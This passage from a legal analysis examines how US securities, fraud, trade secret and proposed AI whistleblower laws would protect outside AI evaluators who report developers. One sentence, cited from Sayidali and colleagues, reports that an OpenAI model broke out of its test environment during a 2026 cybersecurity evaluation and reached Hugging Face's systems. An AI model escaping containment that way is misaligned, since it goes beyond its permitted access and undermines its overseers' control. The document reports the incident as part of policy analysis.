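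Sarbanes-Oxley also created a federal crime that could apply to the developer itself. Under section 1513(e), anyone who intentionally harms a person's livelihood because she gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence can go to prison for up to ten years, even if they are not her employer. A developer that cut off a tester because she had gone to the FBI about securities fraud might commit this crime. But prosecutors decide whether to bring a case, they rarely use the section, and a developer that cites a change in its testing plans would be difficult to convict.

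### The Dodd-Frank Act's own protection

Dodd-Frank separately bans retaliation in a provision that begins "No employer may", as quoted in the Ninth Circuit's *Tayo Daramola v. Oracle America, Inc*. The ban is not limited to public companies and their contractors, so the doubt about METR's status does not affect whether it applies. A nonprofit that dismissed a tester for telling the SEC about a possible securities violation could be liable even if the developer had never listed its shares.

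Dodd-Frank protects an evaluator from retaliation only if she has reported to the SEC. The Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that reporting only to managers is not enough. The SEC's current rules also require her to report in writing and before the retaliation occurs. An evaluator who complains only to the developer and loses her job before reporting to the SEC may have a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley but has none under Dodd-Frank.

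If she meets these conditions, Dodd-Frank is more generous than Sarbanes-Oxley. She can sue without first complaining to the Labor Department, usually has six years to do so, and can recover twice her lost pay. But it has the same main weakness. The Berkeley tester cannot use it against the developer for shutting her out, because the developer is not her employer. The freelance biologist would again have to prove that she is an employee.

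### The False Claims Act, when a developer sells to the government

The False Claims Act makes a company liable for three times the government's loss if it knowingly makes a false claim for public money. A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. She files the complaint under seal, which keeps it secret while the Justice Department decides whether to take over the case.

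The Act's ban on retaliation covers any "employee, contractor, or agent". Congress added contractors and agents in 2009 and removed a phrase that had limited the ban to retaliation by an employer. Of the federal fraud laws, only this Act clearly gives the freelance biologist a claim against the developer. If the developer cancelled her contract because she tried to stop it from defrauding a federal agency, she could seek reinstatement, her legal costs and double her lost pay.

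The employed tester has a good claim against her nonprofit if it dismisses her, but a doubtful one against the developer. She isn't the developer's contractor, though her organisation may be, and courts still generally look for something like an employment relationship between the whistleblower and whoever punished her. The nonprofit might try to claim as a contractor in its own right, but the provision's reference to discrimination "in the terms and conditions of employment" would make that difficult.

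The Act protects efforts to stop a violation as well as lawsuits, so an internal warning can qualify. But some federal courts apply the same stricter rule as California's false claims law to people hired to find problems, so a tester should state in writing that she believes the developer is deceiving the government.

She also needs a connection between the false statement and public money. The connection is clear if the developer told a federal agency that tests had found the model gave no help with biological weapons, and the agency then bought access to that model. It is weak if the agency bought an older model for summarising documents. The Supreme Court requires that the false statement be capable of affecting the government's decision to pay, which may be hard for an evaluator to show because she has probably never seen the contract.

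### Did the developer deceive anyone?

Only one of the Berkeley tester's two findings, the false public statement, can support a report under these laws. If the developer had published nothing about biological weapons, she would have little to report to the SEC, because silence about a danger is not usually securities fraud. New York's section 740, by contrast, would let a freelancer report the danger itself.

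A false statement matters under securities law if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The developer would argue that investors care about revenue and do not read safety reports. It could add that a fine of a few million dollars under SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would be too small to matter to a company of its size. The tester could credibly respond that a company that cannot safely release its next model may lose a large part of its expected sales, and that an attack using the model could expose it to very large legal claims. Her argument is strongest if the model is central to the business and the release is close.

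Smaller discrepancies would be harder to report. Investors may care how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company's public and private estimates were so close that an evaluator would struggle to call the public one deceptive.

If a developer is publicly listed, the tester can compare her results with what it tells shareholders. If the developer repeats a claim from its safety report in an SEC filing after receiving her results, it can no longer use the excuse that it published the report before it had them. Listed companies have to file reports every quarter.

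The ban on securities fraud also covers private share sales, so it protects investors in an unlisted developer. The tester usually will not know what the developer told those investors, but she can point to the public safety report, which any prospective investor could read, and to news of a recent or planned funding round. Her belief that the developer deceived investors is harder to defend if it has raised no money since publishing the report and plans to raise none.

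Evaluators may also be protected when they report fraud against a developer's customers. Section 1514A covers reports of wire fraud, which includes using the internet to obtain money by deception. Hamilton and Waltemath mention an appeals court case, *Lockheed Martin*, in which an employee of a public company relied on mail and wire fraud. A listed developer that uses a false safety claim to sell a model might be defrauding its customers. It is uncertain whether the courts that narrowed *Lawson* would protect a contractor's employee who reported such fraud if it did not harm shareholders.

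The tester needs a sincere and reasonable belief that the developer committed fraud, but not proof. Under one ruling in the Department of Labor's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* digest, an employee only has to communicate the conduct she believes is illegal. The tester therefore does not need to cite the right section of securities law, but she should explain who was misled and why it mattered to them.

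| Law | Which developers | Whom she may tell | Employed tester's claim | Freelance biologist's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 21F-17 | Listed or unlisted | SEC staff | None of her own; the SEC can penalise whoever impedes her | Same |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Listed | Federal agencies, Congress, supervisors | Against the nonprofit, if it is the developer's contractor | Against the developer, if she is legally its employee |
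| Dodd-Frank | Listed or unlisted | SEC, in writing | Against the nonprofit | Against the developer, if she is legally its employee |
| False Claims Act | Those that sell to the government | The government, or managers who could stop the fraud | Against the nonprofit | Against the developer |

The Berkeley tester would do best to write to the SEC before anyone punishes her, describing the false safety report as a possible violation of both securities law and SB 53. California's section 1102.5 protects reports to federal agencies, so both state and federal law could protect the same letter. Unlike section 1102.5, the federal laws have no exclusion for trade secrets. But they protect only "lawful" acts, and the developer might argue that she broke the law by handing over its confidential results. A separate federal immunity for trade secrets would partly rebut that argument.

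The SEC is still poorly suited to handle reports about biological weapons test results. It can fine a developer for misleading investors, but it has no biologists to judge the tests and no power to keep an unsafe model off the market. The developer could satisfy securities law by disclosing the danger to its shareholders, then release the model anyway.

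## Trade secret immunity and the public policy limit on confidentiality agreements

If the Berkeley tester reported the developer to the California Attorney General, the developer could sue her under trade secret law even though she signed no agreement with it. California defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Unpublished test results on an unreleased model may well qualify.

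An external evaluator who was sued for confidentially reporting suspected lawbreaking to a regulator would probably win. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives individuals immunity from trade secret claims if they report suspected lawbreaking in confidence. The immunity doesn't cover breach of contract, but courts can refuse to enforce a promise that conflicts with public policy, and they have often done so for people who reported to a regulator. The main danger is that winning could take years and cost more than the evaluator can afford.

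### What the immunity covers

Section 1833(b) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Exceptions to prohibitions*) gives individuals immunity from civil and criminal liability under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

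The section protects any "individual", so evaluators avoid the disputes over who counts as an employee that arise under most whistleblower laws. It covers the employed tester, the freelance biologist and a hobbyist who attacks a model for a prize. It probably doesn't cover the Berkeley nonprofit itself, so an employee would be safer making the report in her own name.

An evaluator can report to almost any American official and keep her immunity, even if she picks an agency without authority over the violation. An earlier, narrower exception covered only reports to a government body with that authority, but Congress dropped the condition in 2016. The immunity doesn't cover reports to foreign regulators or journalists.

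An evaluator can also show the results to a lawyer before she decides whether to report anything. If her employer later punishes her for a report, she can use the trade secret in her lawsuit against the employer if she files any documents containing it under seal.

The immunity requires a suspected violation of law. If the tester told the Attorney General only that the model gives expert-level help with biological weapons, she would be reporting a danger rather than a suspected violation, and the developer could argue that she had no immunity. She should therefore describe the false safety report as a suspected violation of SB 53 and offer the test results as evidence.

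The developer could also point to the word "solely", because a safety researcher would probably admit that she wanted to prevent an attack as well. She could answer that she disclosed the results only to report a violation, and that preventing an attack was her reason for reporting it. That answer seems right, and it would be hard to defend an immunity that excluded people who cared about the consequences of the crime they reported.

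### The notice rule

An employer must mention the immunity in any contract with an employee that governs trade secrets or other confidential information, or refer there to a policy document that explains how to report suspected violations. For this purpose, an "employee" includes any individual who works for the employer as a contractor or consultant, so the developer must give this notice to the freelance biologist, and the nonprofit must give it to the Berkeley tester. The agreement between the two organisations doesn't seem to need this notice.

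An employer that omits the notice can still sue, but it cannot recover exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) or legal fees under the Act from the person it failed to notify. IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020) cites *Xoran Holdings v. Luick*, in which a federal court in Michigan denied trade secret owners both remedies because they had not given the notice.

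This is a light penalty. The confidentiality agreement stays in force, and the penalty probably doesn't affect a developer that sues a tester who works for another organization and never had a contract with the developer. An evaluator has the immunity even if nobody told her about it, but if she has read only her NDA, she may not know this and may stay silent.

### Who has to prove the immunity, and when

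The first court to publish a decision on the immunity refused to apply it at the start of the case. Timothy Loftus, a director at the insurer Unum, took boxes of documents and a laptop from its offices after company lawyers interviewed him about its claims practices. He returned the laptop and gave the documents to his lawyer. Unum sued, and in December 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts let the trade secret claims go ahead because the court did not yet know what Loftus had taken or what he planned to do with it.

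The judge also ordered Loftus and his lawyer to hand the documents to the court, destroy their copies and give nothing to third parties without permission. Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, objected in *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) that this defeated the purpose of the law. He argued that Congress chose the word "immunity" to spare whistleblowers the expense of a lawsuit as well as the risk of losing one. If a whistleblower swears that she went only to a lawyer or an official, Menell would require the company to produce concrete evidence to the contrary.

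Courts have not gone that far. They generally treat the immunity as an affirmative defence, which the defendant has to prove. In a 2018 California case, *1-800 Remodel v. Bodor*, a federal court could not tell from the early filings what an employee had told a state agency, or whether she had told it in confidence, so the claim against her survived. Seyfarth (2018), a law firm, reported the first dismissal under the immunity, in *Christian v. Lannett*, and concluded that the immunity is easier to invoke for someone who has already sued. That is little help to an evaluator who wants to make a report but has not sued.

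The best precedent for an employed tester is *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, an outside firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. After prosecutors charged a leading Ohio politician in a scandal involving a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, Pircio downloaded 57 of FirstEnergy's files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the SEC. Clearsulting and FirstEnergy sued him together.

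Judge Calabrese dismissed the federal and state trade secret claims before either side had gathered evidence. He agreed that immunity was an affirmative defence, but the companies had attached to their complaint a letter from Pircio's lawyer saying that the files had gone only to the lawyer and to government officials. The companies suggested that Pircio might have had other motives. Calabrese answered that mixed motives made no difference when nobody alleged a wider disclosure. That reasoning should also help a tester who wanted to prevent an attack.

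The companies also argued that Pircio had opened files he did not need for his work, and that the immunity covers disclosing a secret but not acquiring it. Calabrese rejected this argument too, partly because it would make little sense to protect a whistleblower for handing over information but not for obtaining it. But the statute does not excuse unlawful access, so a tester who hacked into an executive's account could still be liable. Calabrese's ruling is also a district court decision, so it does not bind other courts.

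### When a court will refuse to enforce a confidentiality agreement

A developer that can't win a trade secret claim can still sue for breach of contract, which doesn't require proving that the information was a trade secret. Judges deciding whether such a contract conflicts with public policy often turn to section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law. Under that section, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it.

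The defence isn't limited to employees. In *Cariveau v. Halferty* (2000), the California Court of Appeal applied it to a customer, Loralynn Halferty, who had invested in property partnerships that her financial agent controlled. When Halferty asked for her money back, the agent made her sign a promise not to discuss the matter with anyone, including regulators. Halferty complained to the agent's employer anyway. The employer dismissed the agent, and the securities industry's own regulator barred the agent from working with its members. The agent sued Halferty for breach of contract. The court refused to enforce the promise because it helped the agent conceal misconduct from the people who were supposed to supervise her.

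An evaluator's agreement is easier to defend than Halferty's, which the agent wrote to hide something, because a developer usually has honest reasons for secrecy when it signs. *Erhart v. BofI Holding, Inc.* (2017), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, deals with an ordinary agreement of that kind. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at a San Diego bank, reported suspected wrongdoing to the SEC and to the bank's main regulator. After he sued the bank for retaliation, it sued him for breaching his confidentiality agreement and on seven other claims.

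The court accepted that the bank had a significant interest in protecting its trade secrets and its customers' personal details. It then weighed that interest separately against each thing Erhart had done:

- The bank could not enforce the agreement against his reports to the government.
- His copying of bank files might be protected, but he would have to show that the copies were reasonably necessary to support his allegations.
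- Emailing customers' social security numbers to his mother for safekeeping might also be protected, if he had reasonably feared that the bank would destroy the evidence.
- Any leak to the press would be unprotected.

The court relied partly on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code and partly on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The tester could cite both if she sent the SEC the same letter she sent to the Attorney General.

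A person can lose this defence by taking too much. In the Ninth Circuit's *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), Mary Cafasso suspected her employer of defrauding the government. Before she left, she copied almost eleven gigabytes of its data, tens of thousands of pages, choosing whole folders by name without opening the documents. The files included lawyers' confidential advice, other companies' trade secrets and a patent application under a government secrecy order. The appeals court saw "some merit" in a public policy exception but declined to decide whether one existed, because no reasonable version would have covered what she did, and the company won its contract claim.

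Evaluators could easily make Cafasso's mistake. Someone embedded at a developer may fear that it will end her access as soon as she complains, and so copy everything while she can. She would then probably lose the defence.

Going to a newspaper is also very risky. Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025) describes the case of Joshua Callington, who inspected workplaces for UL, an auditing firm, first as a contractor and then as an employee. He told *The New York Times* that audits were failing to detect migrant child labour at suppliers, and gave it confidential documents. UL found that he had transferred more than 76,000 documents to himself, dismissed him and sued. Judge Andrea Wood agreed that he had spoken on a matter of public interest, but held that laws protecting reports to the government do not create a public policy in favour of giving confidential documents to the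 press. Child labour is about as sympathetic a subject as a whistleblower can have, which suggests that an AI evaluator would do no better.

It is less clear whether the defence covers a report about a danger that breaks no law. Section 178 doesn't require a violation, and the tester could cite SB 53 as evidence that California policy favours reporting catastrophic risks to the Attorney General. The developer would reply that SB 53 restricts contracts only where they silence covered employees, and that the Legislature deliberately removed contractors from the bill. That reply is strong, especially because California courts say they should void a contract only when the case is free from doubt, so the tester has another reason to focus her report on the false statement.

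### Subpoenas and the "required by law" clause

An evaluator is safer if the government subpoenas her documents or testimony, because a private confidentiality agreement doesn't excuse anyone from obeying a subpoena, though a judge can limit who sees the evidence. The California Attorney General can issue subpoenas during an investigation, before filing any lawsuit.

The usual exception for disclosures "required by law" lets the recipient comply with a legal order after notifying the owner of the information and giving it time to object in court. The recipient may usually disclose only what the order requires.

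If the developer is concealing something, the required notice alerts it to the investigation before the authorities have the evidence. The warning does less damage if the nonprofit keeps its own copy of the results, because the developer can't destroy that copy.

Some clauses are narrower. Halferty's agreement allowed disclosure under a court order only if the person under the order had not started the inquiry that led to it. If the nonprofit's agreement had that wording, the developer could argue that the exception did not apply because the tester's tip had led to the subpoena. A court would be unlikely to punish the nonprofit for obeying a lawful order, but the nonprofit's lawyers should strike out such wording before it signs.

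### What the tester can give the Attorney General

The tester should first take the results to a lawyer, which the immunity allows. The lawyer can then write to the Attorney General's office in confidence. In the letter, the lawyer should quote the false sentence in the safety report, explain why the tester suspects that it violates SB 53, and attach the results that contradict it. The lawyer should also state that the tester has shared the results with nobody else, as Pircio's lawyer did.

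She should leave out the instructions the model gave for making a weapon. Officials can see from a summary of the tests and scores that the safety report is false, and a court might doubt that disclosing the instructions was reasonably necessary. She should also leave out files she had no permission to open and anything about the developer's unrelated projects. If the office needs more, it can subpoena the nonprofit.

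Attaching the results is still riskier than describing them, because the trade secret exclusion in section 1102.5 could remove her protection from dismissal under that section. She could argue that a disclosure Congress permits does not violate a trade secret's confidentiality, but the federal immunity protects her from liability, and a court might hold that it does not affect whether the nonprofit may dismiss her.

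If she attached the results, these claims would remain possible:

| Claim | Who could sue | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret theft | The developer or the nonprofit could sue the tester | She should win, because of the immunity |
| Breach of contract | The nonprofit could sue the tester; the developer could sue the nonprofit | The public policy defence should succeed if she took only what she needed |
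| Unauthorised computer access | Whoever owns the system | Weak if she used only the access she had |
| Disloyalty, or taking property | The nonprofit could sue the tester | Less certain, because *Erhart* mainly concerned the contract claim |

The developer would also struggle to prove that the breach damaged it, as California law requires in a suit for breach of contract. Competitors learn nothing from a confidential letter to the Attorney General, and any state fine would result from the developer's own false statement. The developer might still ask for a court order forbidding further disclosures, like the one against Loftus, which is a reason for the tester not to leave the results with her lawyer for months before reporting.

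For the freelance biologist, the trade secret analysis is the same, but the developer can also sue her directly for breach of contract. She should check whether the agreement contains the immunity notice. Pircio's employment contract incorporated section 1833(b), and Calabrese held that his employer therefore could not sue him for breach of contract over conduct that the section protects. If other courts follow him, a notice that developers include mainly to preserve their right to extra damages would also exempt reports to the government from the confidentiality agreement. A notice that mentions the statute without making it part of the agreement might not have that effect.

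### Who pays for the lawsuit

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Troutman's *Patterns in Defend Trade Secrets Act Cases* (2026) found that the average federal case took a little over two years to reach summary judgment, when a judge can decide it without a trial, and three years to reach trial. An evaluator may run out of money before a court recognises her immunity. A developer that mainly wants to discourage other evaluators could decide that a lawsuit is worth paying for even if it expects to lose.

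A court can order a company that brings a trade secret claim in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees, and Menell thought Unum should have paid Loftus's. California also lets people ask a judge to strike out state-law claims early if the claims punish them for petitioning the government. If the judge agrees, the company must normally pay their legal fees. This is probably the tester's best protection against the cost of a contract claim, but it doesn't apply to federal trade secret claims.

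A whistleblower may also have to pay the other side's legal fees, as Cafasso did on her former employer's contract claim. The Ninth Circuit took seriously her objection that such awards might deter other whistleblowers, but upheld the award because whistleblowers are not free to commit misconduct without consequences. The freelance biologist should therefore check whether her agreement requires the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees.

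The employed tester cannot be sure that her organisation would cover her costs. Pircio's employer joined its client in suing him, and the developer could press the nonprofit to do the same.

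## The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress

The federal fraud laws give an evaluator little to report if a developer stays silent about a dangerous model. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill before Congress, would go further by letting AI workers report some dangers that break no law. It would protect the freelance biologist from the developer and the Berkeley tester from her own nonprofit. It would probably not protect the tester from the developer, because the bill imposes duties on whoever pays the worker.

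Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, with five co-sponsors from both parties. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill with the same wording in the House that day (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025).

The bill responds to a complaint that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made in a June 2024 open letter about their confidentiality agreements. The signatories added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because the risks they feared were not yet illegal, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

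### What a worker could report, and to whom

One of the two kinds of report the bill covers concerns an "AI security vulnerability", which is any security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology, by theft or other means. An evaluator who found that an intruder could copy a model's weights could report it without showing that anyone would misuse them.

The bill defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who had foreseen this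 and warned the government might have had no protection under existing law.

The most disputed words in the bill are "failure to appropriately respond". *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill but recommends deleting this phrase. It argues that no other federal whistleblower law contains this condition, that a whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the poor response, and that a developer could cite any response in its defense, however cosmetic. The second point is a little overstated, since the bill protects a worker who reasonably believes that the conduct is a violation.

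Still, the condition could hurt an evaluator. If the Berkeley developer had quietly added good safeguards while denying the biological finding, it could claim to have responded appropriately. A tester who found a danger and called the authorities the same day might not yet have a failure to report, because the developer would not have had time to respond.

Because SB 53 is a state law, breaking it would not by itself make the false safety report an AI violation under the bill. Gitau and colleagues would add state AI laws, noting that the whistleblower law for federal employees already covers violations of "any law". As the bill stands, the tester could use the false report as evidence that the developer was not dealing with the danger.

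She could go to the US Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress, whether or not Congress was holding an inquiry. The bill does not specify whether a state agency counts. She would have a decent claim to protection if she reported to California's Attorney General, who runs a law enforcement agency, but Gitau and colleagues recommend that the bill name state officials explicitly. Protection for a report to a foreign regulator is more doubtful.

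The bill also protects internal reports, but only those made to a supervisor or another suitable person at the worker's own employer. A tester employed by an outside evaluation firm would not be protected for raising concerns with the developer's safety officer. The bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press either. Gitau and colleagues would protect such disclosures where official channels had failed or would be futile, or where the danger was imminent and serious.

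### Complaints and remedies

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in federal court and have a jury trial.

The bill sets a six-year limit for lawsuits, with some variations. However, a worker must first file a complaint with the department under the procedure of the federal aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. A worker who waited a year would probably have lost her claim. The procedure's burden of proof favours the worker, as SB 53's does.

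A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Double pay would do little to deter a company if she were a biologist who tests models for a few hours a year, because her lost pay would be small. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation.

No contract could waive these rights. That includes clauses that would force a worker into private arbitration before she could use the bill's remedies.

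### Evaluators whom the developer does not pay

The bill would protect "covered individuals", including current and former employees and independent contractors. The freelance biologist plainly qualifies as a contractor, so the bill would give her the protection that California's legislature took out of SB 53 when it removed contractors. The Berkeley tester would also be covered, because she has an employer.

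The bill's definition of "employer" poses a problem for a tester who works for a nonprofit. It covers anyone in commerce "who pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work provided to the payer. The nonprofit pays the tester, but the developer does not. If the nonprofit is funded by donations, as METR is, the developer may not pay the nonprofit either.

| Evaluator | Who pays her | Who may not retaliate |
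|---|---|---|
| Freelance biologist with a contract in her own name | The developer | The developer |
| Freelance biologist working through her own company | Her company | Probably only her company |
| Entrant in a prize programme who wins nothing | Nobody | Nobody |
| Tester employed by a nonprofit | The nonprofit | The nonprofit |
| Consultant whose firm the developer pays | The firm | The firm |

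A fee from the developer to the evaluator's organisation would not solve the problem, because the definition requires payment to an individual (last row of the table). The phrase "any compensation" might cover a few freelancers who receive no money, such as someone who tests a model in return for free use of it.

Gitau and colleagues conclude that the bill does not protect staff of evaluation organisations against the developer. They attribute this mainly to the definition of "covered individual", although they also want to change the definition of "employer", which seems to be the real obstacle.

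A lawyer for the tester could try a more literal argument. The developer pays its own staff, so it is an "employer". The tester works for a nonprofit, so she is a "covered individual". The bill forbids an employer to blacklist or harass "a covered individual", and that sentence does not require the employer to be her own. The Supreme Court settled a similar ambiguity in *Lawson*. But other parts of the bill weaken this argument. They refer to "the employer of the covered individual", ban discrimination in the terms of her employment or contract work, and list reinstatement as the first remedy. A court would probably hold that only the party that pays her can be liable.

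The bill would protect her against the nonprofit better than Gitau and colleagues' summary might suggest. Its definition of an AI violation covers anyone's breach or failure, so the nonprofit could not lawfully dismiss her for telling a senator about the developer. A claim over such a dismissal is much harder to make under New York's section 740.

### If the developer sues

S. 1792 protects workers from retaliation but contains no immunity from liability. Gitau and colleagues read its ban on waivers as preventing an employer from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against someone who has made a protected report. That reading is sensible in the freelance biologist's case, because having to pay damages for a protected report would take away much of her right to make it. She could also argue that a lawsuit to enforce the agreement was harassment. Unlike the EU directive, however, the bill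 does not require a judge to dismiss the case, so she might have to defend the lawsuit to the end.

The bill offers the Berkeley tester less protection. If the developer is not her employer, the bill does not stop it from suing her. The nonprofit could not use the bill as a defense if the developer sued it over her report, because the bill gives rights only to individuals.

The federal immunity from trade secret claims covers only reports of a suspected violation of law. S. 1792 classes a failure to respond to a danger as an "AI violation", but such a failure would not necessarily be unlawful. An evaluator who reported one could therefore be protected from retaliation under S. 1792 and still face a trade secret claim. The developer might also argue that S. 1792 does not protect the report, because the bill protects only a "lawful act" and misusing trade secrets is not one. Congress could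 fix this by extending the immunity to every report that S. 1792 protects.

A clearer rule would also help evaluators who never get as far as reporting. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban on impeding protected reports, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The ban would make it unlawful even to maintain an agreement that workers could reasonably understand to forbid such reports. However, their draft binds only an "employer", while the SEC's rule binds any person. Unless the draft adopts that wider wording, a developer could keep such a clause in its agreement with a nonprofit.

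### Supporters and objections

In June 2025, 22 groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, whose committee is responsible for the bill. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, they included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The groups argued that insiders had often been the first to warn of risks and many had reported conduct that was dangerous but legal. Encode AI also signed the letter. Three months later, SB 53, a bill Encode had co-sponsored, lost its protection for contractors.

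The most detailed published criticism of the bill comes from supporters who want it to go further. Business groups have had little need to comment because the bill has barely advanced. However, they objected that an early version of SB 53 was too vague in giving workers a right to report "danger", and the same objection would apply to this bill.

Sayidali and colleagues reply, fairly persuasively, that federal law has for decades protected government employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, so courts have experience separating real warnings from general unease. Test results showing expert-level help with a weapon are specific, unlike a worry about the pace of AI research. The reply is weaker for the bill's extra condition about an appropriate response, which has no such history. Like SB 53, the bill addresses much of the worry about trade secrets by limiting who may receive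 a protected report.

### The bill's progress, and later federal proposals

S. 1792 has not become law. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) page lists no later action. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this its best chance of a vote, because Congress treats that bill as must-pass. Congress was still weighing changes to the defence bill in early December, and it is unclear whether the amendment will survive. If the amendment fails, S. 1792 will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and a senator would have to introduce it again.

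In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released for comment a draft of a broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Its whistleblower section repeats the AI Whistleblower Protection Act's definitions of "covered individual" and "employer" almost word for word, so it has the same gap for employed testers.

The draft narrows what people may report in some ways and widens it in others. It drops security vulnerabilities and limits an AI violation to breaches of federal law. It also adds any disclosure protected under the whistleblower law for federal employees, which includes violations of any law and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An evaluator could apparently report a danger without showing that the developer had responded badly. But the provisions it adopts from that law describe disclosures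 by government employees and job applicants, so a developer could argue that they do not cover a private worker's report.

For outside inspectors, the draft's audit rules might matter more than its whistleblower section. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. If the organisation found that a developer was breaking the audit rules in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the US Attorney General within seven days. A developer would be unlikely to win a breach of contract claim over a referral that federal law required. But the duty belongs to the organisation, so it would not help an employee whose managers decided that the risk was not imminent. It also would not apply to an unlicensed nonprofit that tests models by private agreement.

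The law firm ArentFox Schiff's commentary *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass. The draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes audits and incident reports but mentions no protection for whistleblowers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

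The FRONTIER Act could leave the Berkeley tester worse off. BillTrack50, which summarises legislation, reports that the act would override state laws imposing new duties on developers about risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. If it overrode SB 53's ban on false statements, she would lose the clearest violation to report under California's section 1102.5, unless the federal rules contained an equivalent ban.

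### Wording that would cover employed testers

A narrow definition has defeated whistleblowers' claims before, under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, whose whistleblower provision Grassley helped write. Gitau and colleagues report that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under that provision were dismissed, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the Act in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

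For S. 1792, Gitau and colleagues would protect any "person", including an organisation, that has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend "employer" to any entity that can influence the person's work for the developer under a written contract, whether or not it pays. This would cover METR, but "influence" is a loose word, and companies with little to do with testing might find themselves liable. It would be simpler to name the developer. Four changes to the bill would do most of the work:

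- **Covered individual:** add anyone who tests or reviews an AI system under an agreement between its developer and her or her organisation, paid or unpaid.
- **Employer:** for such a person, add the developer that made the agreement.
- **Retaliation:** add ending, restricting or refusing to renew her access, or her organisation's, because of a protected report.
- **Liability:** bar any claim against her or her organisation for making a protected report.

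The third change is necessary even with the second. A developer could shut out the nonprofit without changing the tester's salary or job title, and then argue that it had not altered the terms of her employment. The remedies would also need attention, because double back pay would not help a tester who had lost no pay, and the nonprofit would have no claim unless the bill also protected organisations. A court could restore access under the bill's provision for "any other appropriate remedy", but Congress would do better to list restored access expressly, since an evaluator who gets back in after the model's release has lost the chance to prevent the harm.

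## Auditors, nuclear contractors and aviation contractors: how other industries protect outside inspectors

If Congress wanted to protect outside AI evaluators, it could borrow from industries where outsiders have long seen companies' secrets. Accountants who audit listed companies must tell the authorities if they find certain kinds of wrongdoing, and the client cannot treat the report as a breach of confidence. For contractors' staff at nuclear plants and airlines, Congress let individual workers decide whether to report wrongdoing and banned companies all along the chain of contracts from retaliating.

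### Section 10A: when an accountant must go to the SEC

Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995. It applies to accounting firms that audit companies with publicly registered securities. The U.S. Code's *§ 78j–1* sets out the procedure:

1. The firm comes across information suggesting that the company may have broken a law. Any law counts, whether or not the breach affects the accounts.
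2. The firm decides whether a breach is likely and what it could cost the company, including fines and damages.
3. It informs management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows, unless the breach is clearly inconsequential.
4. It reports directly to the board if the breach has a material effect on the accounts, senior management has not dealt with it properly, and the firm expects to resign or depart from its standard audit opinion as a result.
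5. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and send the firm a copy of the notice.
6. If the firm receives no copy, it has one more business day to send the SEC its own report.

A firm that resigns must still send the report. If it wilfully fails to, the SEC can fine the firm and anyone else who caused the failure, which could include a partner who told colleagues to drop the matter.

The client cannot sue the firm over any finding or statement in its report to the SEC. Confidentiality agreements also usually allow disclosures "required by law", which would normally cover a report that a statute compels but not a voluntary one.

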